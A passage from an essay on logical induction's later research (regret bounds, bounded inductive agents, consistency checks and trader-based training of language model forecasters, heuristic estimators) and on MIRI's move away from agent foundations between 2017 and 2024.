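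The program may be working correctly, because LIA sets its prices against the traders that have joined so far. In this package the user supplies one trader with each observation, and presumably no trader in the sample compares the two sentences. The package shows that the definitions can be turned into code, but nobody had disputed that. Nobody seems to have published a run on a real mathematical question or measured how quickly the prices improve.

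There also seems to be no machine-checked version of the paper's proofs. A machine-checked proof would settle any doubt about whether LIA meets the criterion, but the critics had already accepted that it does.

### Incomplete models and regret bounds

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017), the first theoretical extension, moved the market from logic to forecasting observations. Suppose that every second bit in a sequence copies the one before it, while the rest come from a source too complicated for the forecaster to model. A Bayesian's hypotheses each assign probabilities to all the bits. If none of them fits the complicated bits, the Bayesian is not guaranteed to learn the copying rule. Kosoy allowed a hypothesis to state the rule and leave everything else open. Such a hypothesis corresponds to the set of all probability distributions under which the rule holds.

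Each incomplete model has gamblers whose bets are sure to profit if the model is correct. For the copying rule, one gambler might bet on a copy whenever the forecaster gives it a probability below 90 percent. As in LIA, the forecaster chooses probabilities that prevent the gamblers from winning without limit. Kosoy proved that if the true source satisfies any model on an infinite list, the forecasts converge to agreement with that model.

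This guarantee is still asymptotic. Kosoy described it as a counterpart to the merging of opinions, which gives no rate of convergence either. The forecaster also still takes a lot of computation to run, because choosing the probabilities again means finding a fixed point.

A regret bound would supply the missing numbers. In the textbook case, a forecaster follows the advice of N experts for T rounds and loses between nothing and one point in each. A standard method of weighting the experts by their records keeps its total loss within

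√(T ln N / 2)

of the best expert's. With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds this comes to about 186 points, or less than 2 percent of a point per round. Nobody has to know which expert is best, and the bound holds for every sequence of events. It is therefore uniform over the experts, in the sense that nostalgebraist found missing from logical induction.

Kosoy, later with Alexander Appel, proved regret bounds for agents that use incomplete models to choose actions. An opponent may pick any distribution the model allows, and the bounds limit how far the agent's total reward can fall below what it could have guaranteed by knowing the model from the start. The bounds limit how long the guarantee takes to apply, but only for restricted classes of models. Appel and Kosoy's general results of 2025 don't address how much computation the agent needs, and they don't provide a fast logical inductor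 with a known time by which its guarantees hold.

Critch, a co-author of "Logical Induction", acknowledged the same gap in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). He and David Krueger wrote that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a task, and no upper bound on what a limited reasoner can do. The theorems in "Logical Induction" describe what a logical inductor will eventually get right, but someone worried about a dangerous system would also want to know what it can't work out with a given amount of computing power. Critch and Krueger thought that a theory with predictive power could make some machine learning experiments unnecessary, since researchers would know the results beforehand.

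*Bounded Oracle Induction* rebuilds the algorithm using a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. Kakutani's fixed point theorem, which generalizes Brouwer's, implies that such an oracle exists. In the bounded version, the programs have limited running time. The reconstruction makes the algorithm tidier by removing the distinction between a trader and the formula it submits. It still requires a lot of computation, because the oracle's answers are themselves a fixed point that has to be found.

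### Bounded inductive agents

The most thorough attempt to avoid the fixed point, *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), does not price sentences at all. Its agent faces an endless series of choices and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each. A hypothesis is a program that outputs a recommended option and a promised reward for taking it. Roughly, a rational agent tests every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follows those whose recommendations deliver the promised reward.

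One way to build such an agent is to hold an auction among hypotheses. Each hypothesis has some money, and in each round it bids the reward it promises. The agent follows the highest bidder that can afford its bid, collects the bid and pays out whatever reward the option brings. Suppose one option always pays 30 cents, and the other pays a dollar if a program too slow to run would print a 1. One hypothesis recommends the second option and promises 60 cents. If the option pays off only 40 percent of the time, the hypothesis loses 20 cents on average whenever it wins. It soon runs out of money, and the hypothesis recommending the safe option takes over. But a third hypothesis that recommends the risky option and promises 40 cents will break even, so it can outbid the hypothesis recommending the safe option indefinitely.

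The agent also gives each hypothesis a small allowance from time to time, so that one with a bad record can pay for another test. Since no hypothesis can spend money it doesn't have, the total rewards promised in the bids the agent accepts can exceed the total it receives by at most the sum of the allowances. If the allowances total √T dollars after T rounds, the agent's average overestimate is at most 1 cent by round 10,000. So for the half of the definition that requires the agent not to overestimate rewards, it is possible to calculate how many rounds are enough to bring the average overestimate below a given level.

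The agent needs little computation by the standards of logical induction. A bid doesn't depend on the other bids in the same round, so there is no circular problem to solve. The agent runs the hypotheses it has admitted and picks the largest bid. If each takes t² steps in round t, and the agent has admitted ten of them, the round takes about 10t² steps plus some bookkeeping. The number of admitted hypotheses has to grow without limit, but it may grow as slowly as the designer likes, so an agent that must compete with quadratic-time hypotheses can run in slightly more than quadratic time.

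The other half of the definition is still asymptotic. A good hypothesis may be far down the list, and the agent may take a long time to start considering it and then to test it often enough. Testing can also do harm, because the agent learns about an option only by taking it. The harm is small in a series of small bets, but an agent that has to test every hypothesis will eventually follow one that recommends something irreversible. The agent also doesn't maintain probabilities for logically related sentences, which was the original purpose of logical induction.

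The theory still covers choices whose consequences the agent can't compute. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that logical omniscience leads to contradictions when an agent's surroundings contain a description of the agent, as happens when another player predicts its move. They proved a folk theorem for their agents, a type of game theory result that describes the range of behaviour players can settle on in a long series of games.

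Theorists still regard this kind of problem as a natural use for logical induction. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey inviting mathematicians into the field, discusses FairBot, a program that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. A limited proof search either finds the proof or doesn't, and the survey presents logical induction as one way to give an agent degrees of belief when it hasn't found one.

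### Betting against language model forecasters

Research on forecasting produced a finite measure of exploitability by a different method. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) wanted to grade forecasts of distant events before the outcomes were known. They asked a language model logically related questions in separate queries, treated its answers as market prices, and calculated the profit a trader could guarantee at those prices.

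Their market uses a logarithmic rule. A trader who moves the price of a claim from p to p′ gets ln p′ − ln p dollars if the claim is true and ln(1 − p′) − ln(1 − p) dollars if it is false. A negative amount is a loss. Suppose a model gives an event a 50 percent chance and its negation 60 percent. A trader can move the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55. If the event happens, the trader loses 10.6 cents on the first claim and makes 11.7 on the second, and if it doesn't, the trader makes 9.6 cents and loses 8.6. Either way the profit is about a cent. For forecasts a and b of an event and its negation, the largest profit that a trader can guarantee is

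−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

Forecasts of 89 percent and 1 percent also miss a total of 100 by ten points, but the formula gives a profit of 5.7 cents. The rule's penalty for inconsistency is larger near certainty, where a change of a few points can mean that an event is several times as likely.

Paleka and colleagues used ten checks of this kind. One compares the probabilities a model gives to a claim and to a paraphrase of it. Another tests whether the probability of P, multiplied by the probability of Q given P, equals the probability of both P and Q. They drew 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated another 1,000 from news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. Most of the models answered 5,000 sets of related questions. On 58 percent of the negation checks built from the forecasting sites, a bettor could have made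 a guaranteed profit of at least a cent from the probabilities given by OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models then available.

The models that were harder to exploit also tended to forecast better. The team measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared distance between a forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. On the questions from forecasting sites, the correlation between inconsistency and inaccuracy was 0.92 for the check on conditional probabilities and 0.62 for all ten checks together. On the news questions, the figures were 0.71 and 0.49. The negation check had much lower correlations, 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second. Some of the agreement arises because better models are better at both tasks. But the models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, predicted their forecasting less well, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.38.

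The next experiment counts against the hope that removing inconsistencies will make a reasoner more accurate. A trader who exploits inconsistent forecasts moves the prices until they are consistent, so the team used those prices as new forecasts. They applied this correction up to four times to forecasts from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but they did not reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate. A forecaster that answers 50 percent to every question would pass the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly. Dewey's worry that approximations would lose the theory's attractive properties applies here, although Paleka and colleagues weren't trying to approximate logical induction. They credit the framework to earlier work by Lukas Fluri, Paleka and Florian Tramèr, take the market rule from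 the economist Robin Hanson, and do not cite "Logical Induction".

### Training a model against traders

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, acknowledges drawing on logical induction and comes close to the experiment that Garrabrant and colleagues left open in 2016. The paper uses simple traders, replaces the exhaustive search for prices with gradient descent, and includes the traders' guaranteed profit in the error that training reduces. However, it studies a language model's beliefs about everyday facts rather than mathematics.

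Each trader may combine at most k related claims. With k = 2, it can bet on a claim and its negation, or on two phrasings of one question. With k = 3, it can use the rule that if A is higher than B and B is higher than C, then A is higher than C. For a fixed k, a program can find the best trade in polynomial time, whereas checking all the claims together for consistency is NP-complete. Dragonevskiy calls a model's resistance to such traders its degree of understanding. The term overstates what resistance shows, since a model can be consistently wrong, and Dragonevskiy accepts that coherence isn't enough for knowledge.

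The study gives a reason to expect inconsistency even from a perfectly trained predictor. Suppose half the texts in a training set come from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it, and the two write in different styles. If the author who asserts the claim wrote 70 percent of the texts in the first style and 30 percent of those in the second, a perfect predictor will give the claim a 70 percent chance when asked in the first style and 30 percent when asked in the second. A trader can then sell a share that pays $1 if the claim is true for 70 cents, buy another for 30 cents, and keep 40 cents whether or not the claim is true. More data won't help, because the predictions already match the texts. The inconsistency arises because a user's choice of phrasing is no evidence about the claim.

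Before training anything, Dragonevskiy measured four small models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). He planned to give up if the median guaranteed profit was below 5 cents per dollar staked in every model, because there would be too little inconsistency to work on. All four medians were below 2.5 cents. Only a later analysis, outside the original plan, found larger profits in particular places. A trader could exploit inconsistencies between two question formats to make an average of 15 cents from the smallest model and 6 cents from the largest. The largest model was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities, but a trader could typically make over 40 cents on its beliefs about the heights of mountains.

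Training the smallest model against the best available trader nearly eliminated the profits from negation. But in two of the four runs, the model's probabilities also stopped tracking the truth, and it did no better than chance on questions that required a chain of comparisons. Dragonevskiy found two ways for this to happen. A model can give everything a probability of one half, or it can give extreme probabilities that are consistent with each other but have little to do with the facts. Both protect it from traders who look only for contradictions.

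A second experiment added a penalty, which Dragonevskiy calls an anchor, for wrong probabilities on claims whose truth was known. The table compares the original model with ten runs trained only to answer factual questions and ten that also had the anchor and the traders. Profits are in dollars per dollar staked.

| Measure | Original model | Factual training only | With anchor and traders |
|---|---|---|---|
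| Profit from a claim and its negation (median) | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Profit from two question formats (mean) | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Profit from chains of comparisons (mean) | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% |

None of the traders used in training bet on chains of comparisons, so the improvement on those chains suggests that some of the consistency spread beyond the mistakes the traders could detect. A later run with the anchor and no traders showed that all of the improvement across question formats came from the traders. On negation, the anchor alone reduced the profit from 0.282 to 0.118, and the traders produced the rest of the reduction.

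In LIA, the theorems that the deductive process outputs play the role of the anchor. A test for contradictions has no such source of truth, and neither did the correction that Paleka and colleagues applied to GPT-4o-mini. Both experiments support a modest lesson from the 2016 design, that traders need facts to bet on as well as inconsistencies.

The method was less dependable on a model with 7 billion parameters. It removed the negation profits, but one of four runs collapsed on factual questions, and the experiment failed its own standards for accuracy and stability. Dragonevskiy found that the untrained model was already almost completely certain of most of its answers. This kind of trader cannot profit from a model that assigns 100 percent to a claim and 0 percent to its negation, even if the claim is false, so part of the apparent consistency was overconfidence.

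"Logical Induction" had asked whether a cut-down program could learn to respect logical patterns. The experiment showed that a small language model can learn to respect a few such patterns. It did not test for the property that made LIA remarkable, the ability to recognise a series of theorems long before their proofs arrive. It provides measurements, which the critics had said were missing, but no guarantees, asymptotic or otherwise.

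### Heuristic estimators

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021 and took a different approach there to uncertainty about computations. Mathematicians can make estimates by assuming that quantities are independent until someone gives a reason to think otherwise, and in 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed to formalize this practice. For example, if N is large, independence would make the chance that N and N + 2 are both prime about 1/(ln N)². But if N is odd, so is N + 2, which doubles the estimate. A similar argument about divisibility by 3 then reduces it by a quarter. A heuristic estimator would be a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a list of such arguments and returns a best guess.

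LIA learns how much to trust each trader from its track record, while a heuristic estimator would work from the structure of the calculation. This difference matters for safety if a neural network does something disastrous on one input in a billion. The network's past behavior may include no examples of the disaster, but an estimator might be able to work out how often it happens from the weights, which determine that frequency.

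In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested a small version of this on transformer language models with up to four layers. They tried to estimate the probability of outputs too rare for ordinary sampling to find. One family of methods fitted a simple probability distribution to the network's internal activity and extrapolated from it. The other, importance sampling, searched for inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrected the estimate for that choice of inputs. Both did better than ordinary sampling, but importance sampling, an improved form of testing, did better than the extrapolation methods, which are closer to the theory. The extrapolation methods could at least be run on a real network, which nobody has managed with LIA.

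### The proofs of 2026

Garrabrant and colleagues opened their paper with the uncertainty that students of mathematics feel about well-supported conjectures. Their first example was the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis he had found with Claude, the company's language model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

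The next day volunteers certified it. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that it proves exactly the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several proof checkers accepted the result. Two of them have been proved, assuming set theory, never to accept a false result.

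The accounts of how Alpöge and Claude found the proof do not mention anything like a logical inductor. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a statement in which Alpöge describes steering Claude towards a combination of two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, after which it outpaced him. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) repeats Quanta Magazine's comparison of these months of expert guidance with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. An earlier result about the zeros of the zeta function, the subject of the hypothesis, emerged unintentionally when someone asked Claude to work on the hypothesis. Anthropic had two mathematicians examine that result while Claude and another employee translated it into Lean.

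These successes are evidence against the hope that programs that reason about mathematics would be modeled on logical induction, since trained networks succeeded first without it. The successes don't refute MIRI's safety argument, because Soares had said all along that people could build a highly capable AI without understanding good reasoning. If anything, they make Taylor's premise more plausible, since the proof came largely from reasoning that nobody designed. Alpöge released no human-readable paper, and written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages.

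A proof checker also removes part of the original problem, because Claude's confidence in a step doesn't matter if Lean will reject the step when it is wrong. Logical induction is about what to believe before a proof arrives, and the record of such forecasts in 2026 is poor. In July, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they expected one around 2035. Mowshowitz reports that Claude, asked about the chance that such an effort would succeed within 40 days, answered 0.05 percent and called anything above 0.5 percent "badly miscalibrated". Within a week of the proof, the price of a bet that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5 percent to over 50 percent, which Mowshowitz considered an overreaction. These forecasts are all about when people or machines will find a proof, so they mix logical uncertainty with ordinary uncertainty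 about the world.

LIA could not have helped the forecasters. If the lines of Alpöge's proof average 40 characters, the proof is about 680 million characters long. The standard deductive process allows proofs one character longer each day, so it would reach this one around day 680 million. The theory does not constrain the probability LIA assigns to this sentence on any earlier day.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, expected the methods behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". No one can definitely test whether a new AI system will behave well in situations its designers never imagined, so people who ask a model that question have to rely on its probabilities. Paleka and Dragonevskiy found ways to bet against such probabilities and win, though in far weaker models than the one that helped with the proof.

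## How MIRI moved away from agent foundations, 2017 to 2024

While a few researchers were trying to make logical induction usable, MIRI put its largest research effort into a different project, which it began in 2017 and mostly kept secret. It continued to support agent foundations alongside that project until June 2024, when it let the team go, nearly eight years after the paper on logical induction. MIRI gave reasons other than the critics' objections at every stage, and the order of events makes it hard to treat those objections as the main cause, although letting the team go can look like a late admission that the critics were right.

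### Shorter timelines and a turn to software

In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), published seven months after "Logical Induction", MIRI wrote that its senior staff now thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, was likely to arrive sooner than they had believed. One reason was that AlphaGo had gone within a few months from being unable to beat the weakest Go professionals to beating the strongest, without any large conceptual advance. MIRI took this as a sign that AI might need fewer breakthroughs to match people in other areas. Its researchers disagreed about dates, and their combined estimate still gave a medium to high chance that nobody would have built AGI by 2035.

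MIRI said that shorter timelines affected which lines of research were likely to produce results in time, and made it more likely that AGI would share features with "present-day machine learning systems". This is the closest MIRI came to accepting the objection that its theory didn't fit trained systems, but it drew no conclusion against logical induction. In the same post, MIRI reported that its decision theorists were replacing proof-based methods with probabilistic ones, which meant using logical inductors and trying to improve them.

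MIRI also announced some exploratory research that it would keep private until at least late 2017, partly to avoid helping anyone build AGI sooner. On the same day, MIRI (2017) advertised for software engineers to work on projects related to machine learning. In December MIRI (2017) told donors that it planned to hire about ten research staff over two years, most of them software engineers. It had previously planned to grow slowly to between 13 and 17 researchers and stay at that size.

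MIRI first scaled back the machine learning programme it had started in 2016. The programme's researchers left on good terms for other projects, and MIRI reduced its focus on the work. MIRI explained in *2017 in review* (2018) that it had found these problems "less obviously tractable than our other research agendas". Agent foundations remained a major focus. If the critics had persuaded MIRI to concentrate on trained systems, it would presumably have kept the machine learning programme and scaled back agent foundations.

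### Logical induction as a cure for confusion

Soares gave the fullest public account of the new programme in *2018 Update* (November 2018). The programme's most ambitious aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent that would be just as widely applicable but would produce systems that people could understand and align. The team wrote software to test its ideas, much of it in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. Soares wrote that the new methods would not "sort cat pictures from non-cat pictures anytime soon". He also warned readers who weren't excited by logical inductors that they probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either, because it approached the same sort of problem from new angles. The new programme was therefore not a move from impractical theory to practical engineering.

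Soares also gave MIRI's most direct answer to the complaint that nobody could use logical induction. He wrote that theories like it have no practical relevance to working machine learning researchers, "and they're not supposed to". Their purpose was what MIRI called deconfusion, becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity. At ten he was confused about how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, as were the best mathematicians of 1700. By 20 he wasn't, because he had learned the better concepts that later mathematicians had worked out. Similarly, a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, even in principle, and now they could. This excited Soares more than any particular algorithm or theorem in the paper.

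By this standard, the objections about running time and limits are irrelevant. But the standard is difficult for outsiders to apply, because the main evidence that researchers are less confused is their own report, whereas anyone can check whether an algorithm runs. Soares acknowledged that the case for the new work rested mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from concrete demonstrations.

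The programme's origins predate the criticism of logical induction. Fallenstein had started its predecessor around 2015, and at least one of the new directions drew heavily on ideas that Soares had been considering that year. Garrabrant and colleagues had not yet published their algorithm, and Open Philanthropy had not yet commissioned its reviews. By 2018 MIRI also had more money and had found work that good engineers could do. Soares wrote that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only by hiring an unusual kind of mathematician.

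Outsiders' lack of interest in work like logical induction made MIRI more willing to stop publishing. MIRI had adopted a policy of keeping most results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares gave several reasons for the policy, including the risk that insights about alignment would also help people build more powerful AI. He added that withholding results would have felt like a greater loss if outsiders had shared MIRI's concerns, but that most people in the field "look at us kind of funny" when MIRI's staff say they are excited about things like logical induction. He did not give this reaction as a reason to stop the research.

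Work on agent foundations also continued in public. Its biggest publication of 2018 was *Embedded Agency*, in which Demski and Garrabrant presented the old problems as parts of a single one, how an agent should reason and decide when it is part of the world it is reasoning about. Eisenstat solved a version of the problem of when an agent can trust its successor, for agents uncertain about logic. He also solved, within ordinary Bayesian reasoning, one of the problems that had led MIRI to look beyond it. Someone who chooses which proofs to show a Bayesian reasoner may be able to raise and lower its confidence in some other claim at will, and Eisenstat constructed a reasoner that resists this.

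MIRI graded its public progress on each topic from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). It grouped logical uncertainty with the problem of how a machine can do induction about a world that contains it. This combined topic received the highest grade in 2015 and 2016, but its grade then fell sharply. The table shows these grades beside MIRI's total spending.

| Year | Spending | Progress on logical uncertainty and related problems |
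|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.65 million | 5 |
| 2016 | $1.73 million | 5 |
| 2017 | $2.1 million | 2 |
| 2018 | $3.75 million | 1 |
| 2019 | about $6 million | no grade |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | no grade |
| 2022 | $5.4 million | no grade |
| 2024 (projected) | $5.6 million | no grade |

In March 2017, Soares had predicted that year's grade based on how many hours researchers would spend on each topic and how easy he expected progress to be. The drop therefore partly reflects MIRI's choices about where to put its effort. Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations research, had predicted a 3 for 2018. In its *2018 in review* (2019), MIRI cautioned that the grades were not a good guide to its overall progress because more of the year's work had stayed private than Garrabrant had expected. Even so, the public record contains no later result on logical uncertainty that MIRI rated as highly as the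 one from 2016.

### The failure of the 2017 programme

By December 2019 MIRI had nearly met its hiring target. MIRI (2019) reported eight new research staff in two years, with a ninth about to start, which would bring the research team to 20, up from three in mid-2015. Soares felt that the new programme was making steady progress, but more slowly than he had expected. He was disappointed by how much time had gone into clarifying his own concepts instead of producing results.

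A year later, in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether to blame the way they had carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. The decision to give up was partly due to his view that the field was working to a deadline, and that research too slow to meet it should be replaced by something else. Some staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the project, and others began exploring new ideas.

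This announcement concerned only the programme that began in 2017, and work on agent foundations continued at MIRI. MIRI named two pieces as its most interesting public work of 2020, and both were theoretical. One was Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a mathematical description of agency in which the boundary between an agent and its surroundings depends on how one divides up the situation. The other was infra-Bayesianism, the theory of incomplete models that Kosoy had developed with Appel. Demski's own highlights included the essay *Radical Probabilism*, which drew out the philosophical lessons of logical induction.

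The failure did not persuade MIRI's leaders to adopt the methods their critics preferred. They remained pessimistic about most other alignment proposals and thought their next projects were unlikely to resemble anything popular outside MIRI. The theorists did change some of their methods. Around December 2018, Demski moved towards learning theory, Kosoy's field. He said this was because he no longer thought learning and decision-making should be treated as separate problems, and did not mention the weakness of guarantees that hold only in the limit.

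### The turn to policy and communications

For the next two years MIRI looked for a better plan while supporting, on a smaller scale, both agent foundations and what remained of the 2017 programme. It found a new direction in 2023, and in January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that MIRI would prioritise policy and communications over research. It would try to get the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, and explain to the public why this was necessary.

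Bourgon's two main reasons were that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and that OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more impressive than some MIRI staff expected. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was that AGI would arrive in nine years. Meanwhile, the public and policymakers had been more receptive to warnings than MIRI expected. Bourgon had taken part in a US Senate forum where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests how likely they thought AI was to lead to a doomsday scenario.

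Soares and Yudkowsky went further, believing that people should find ways to make themselves smarter before attempting to align superhuman AI. That argument counts against any technical programme, however practical its methods. At least one person at MIRI disagreed with the new priorities and wanted to keep a substantial research effort that would use experience from agent foundations to help develop safety standards.

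At the end of 2024, MIRI again said it had changed direction because research, both its own and the wider field's, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". This judgment therefore also applied to work on trained systems, including the kind that MIRI's critics had recommended in 2016 and 2017.

### "Parting ways" and "eliminated"

In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would be "parting ways with MIRI" at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but as AI advanced they became increasingly pessimistic about this type of work producing significant results "within the relevant timeframes", and moved on to other priorities. MIRI praised the team for some "stellar work".

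Demski (2024) described the same event more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, writing in August that MIRI had "eliminated" the team as part of its change of strategy. He had by then been out of a job for a little over a month. Much of his research time in the first half of the year had gone into discussions about the decision, and later into applying for grants and jobs. People inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue roughly the same research.

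Demski's "eliminated" is more accurate than the newsletter's "parting ways", which could describe a separation that both sides wanted. The newsletter also makes clear that MIRI's leaders made the decision. But the two accounts agree on the facts. Both describe the decision as part of a wider change of strategy, and neither attributes it to a fault in logical induction.

MIRI's leaders had also considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which a charity handles money donated for a particular project and the project runs itself. One outsider at first thought the separation was a serious mistake, but changed their mind after talking to the team. The outsider argued that a separate organisation could raise its own money and set its own agenda, and would be healthier for the team than one that had little hope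 in the work.

Another reader of the newsletter asked why MIRI would not at least sponsor the team. MIRI wanted governments to halt AI development, and the reader reasoned that a halt was meant to gain time for something, such as slow theoretical research. A MIRI staff member replied that MIRI still supported some alignment research, and that its leaders lacked "enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular" to keep funding it, although he was glad the work existed. This suggests that short timelines were not the only reason, and that the leaders also considered agent foundations less promising than some other research. They do not seem to have published their reasons for that judgement. Doubts like those of the critics may have contributed, but so may the team's results since 2016.

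### Whether the objections changed MIRI's mind

The objection about running time is unlikely to have changed MIRI's mind, because Garrabrant and colleagues had already conceded it in the paper itself. Soares conceded it again two years later without apparent regret, and the programme he was describing was just as remote from practical use. Soares, Yudkowsky, Bourgon and Garrabrant seem never to have cited either this objection or the one about limits as a reason for cutting back on agent foundations. The agent foundations team also outlasted both the machine learning programme of 2016 and the main effort on its successor, which would be surprising if MIRI had decided that the theory's impracticality disqualified it.

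The case that MIRI came to accept the third objection is stronger. Open Philanthropy's advisors had thought agent foundations especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. By 2024 most of MIRI's researchers expected AGI well within that time, and its leaders no longer expected agent foundations to produce significant results soon enough, which is close in practice to what the advisors had concluded.

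But MIRI reached that conclusion for a different reason. The critics doubted that even a finished theory of ideal reasoning would explain much about neural networks, whereas Soares and Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would finish the theory in time. The two sides also disagreed about what to do next. Dewey and Christiano wanted to develop safer ways of training AI systems, while MIRI concluded that governments should stop companies from building much more powerful ones.

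The failure of the 2017 programme provides little direct evidence about logical induction, because MIRI never published the programme's technical content. Still, the programme and agent foundations were both based on the premise that researchers should look for new foundations instead of trying to make existing methods safer, so the programme's failure may have reduced the leaders' confidence in that approach as a whole. But Soares was unsure whether the theory was at fault, and MIRI kept the agent foundations team for another three and a half years. MIRI's growing hope in policy had even less to do with the objections, because it came from the reactions of politicians and the public.

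### Funders and recruits

MIRI's income grew after the paper on logical induction appeared, although the objections could have turned donors or potential staff against it without convincing its leaders. The advisors' doubts had reduced Open Philanthropy's first grant, but that was before the paper. MIRI raised $5.85 million in 2017, more than two and a half times as much as in 2016. About 42 percent of this was in cryptocurrency, which had risen greatly in value, but 2017 would have been a record year even without those gifts. Open Philanthropy increased its support partly because of a favourable review of logical induction. In 2020 it gave MIRI $4.38 million, three and a half times what it had given in 2017.

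MIRI was not short of money when the agent foundations team left. It expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years of planned activities, and had not held a formal fundraiser since 2019. These figures don't show that donors wanted to fund agent foundations in particular. Fiscal sponsorship would have tested that, since the team would have depended on money given specifically for its work, but MIRI decided against it.

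The evidence about recruits is less clear. MIRI found it hard to expand the agent foundations team, and much easier to hire engineers for the 2017 programme. It said this was because agent foundations required people who closely shared its sense of which problems were worth pursuing, and did not report that candidates had turned the work down because of the objections. Applications to its summer programme on AI alignment rose from 50 for 20 places in 2017 to more than 170 for 30 places in 2018, when the programme was more mathematical. Some of those applicants may have had no interest in logical induction, but there is no sign in these figures that mathematicians were avoiding MIRI. Secrecy may have been a greater obstacle. Soares had predicted that secrecy would make it harder to attract researchers, get criticism from outsiders and raise money.

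### Research without experiments

Logical induction's impracticality could still have contributed to the retreat, even if no critic changed anyone's mind. Researchers get few experimental results from a theory that nobody can run on a real problem. They have to choose their next direction by taste, which makes it hard to expand the team or tell whether it is making progress. Soares described the appeal of the 2017 programme in similar terms, saying that it seemed to "give out its own guideposts" more than agent foundations did and that the researchers could use software to test their intuitions.

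If this is right, the critics had identified a real cause of the slow progress that MIRI later gave as its reason for stopping. But there is evidence that it was not the main cause. The 2017 programme had software, engineers and several times the budget of MIRI's earlier years, and its leaders abandoned it as too slow more than three years before they let the theorists go. Demski blamed secrecy for some of the delay. He thought private research went significantly slower because it lacked the feedback that public research receives, though some of his colleagues at MIRI disagreed.

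## Whether the investment paid off, argued from 2018 to 2026

People who disagree about whether agent foundations was worth the investment often judge it by different standards. Some look for safer AI systems, some for new theorems or clearer concepts, and some for researchers who learned the subject and kept working on it. Logical induction produced new theorems, which its critics accept, but it hasn't made any known AI system safer. Most of the argument is therefore about whether the theory helped anyone think more clearly about reasoning, and whether clearer thinking about ideal reasoning would help with real machines.

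### What the work cost

MIRI seems never to have published a separate cost for logical induction. It spent about $3.4 million in total across 2015 and 2016, so the paper and the work leading up to it cost no more than that in those years. According to *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, 251 donors gave $589,248 in the 2016 fundraiser, about $160,000 short of the target, and later gifts made up the difference.

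Any figure for the cost of the team's later years is a guess. If MIRI employed five theorists from 2017 to mid-2024, at $200,000 a year each including overheads, the total would be about 37 researcher-years and $7.5 million. MIRI spent nearly $20 million on all its activities between 2017 and 2020 alone, so on these assumptions the theorists accounted for a minority of its spending.

When MIRI raised money again in 2025, a reader asked for a list of its outputs and budgets over several years. A MIRI employee answered that it publishes some of this in some years, but that it mainly appeals to donors willing to fund a range of unusual projects without a full justification of each. The employee added that donors who want a specific, known product should give MIRI less. This position is consistent, but it means outsiders can't calculate a return on agent foundations even if they agree on what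 to count.

### Realism about rationality

Whether the theory could be useful depends partly on whether good reasoning has a precise theory. In September 2018 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo gave the name "realism about rationality" to the belief that it does. Physicists can define momentum with an equation and prove things about it, but biologists can't do the same for evolutionary fitness because an organism's fitness depends on its whole body and everything around it. A realist, in Ngo's sense, thinks intelligence is more like momentum. Ngo thought it was more like fitness, since reasoning in people, animals and neural networks all looks messy. Christiano apparently had a similar intuition. Taylor's 2017 summary of his views includes the idea that the details of good reasoning are probably "messy".

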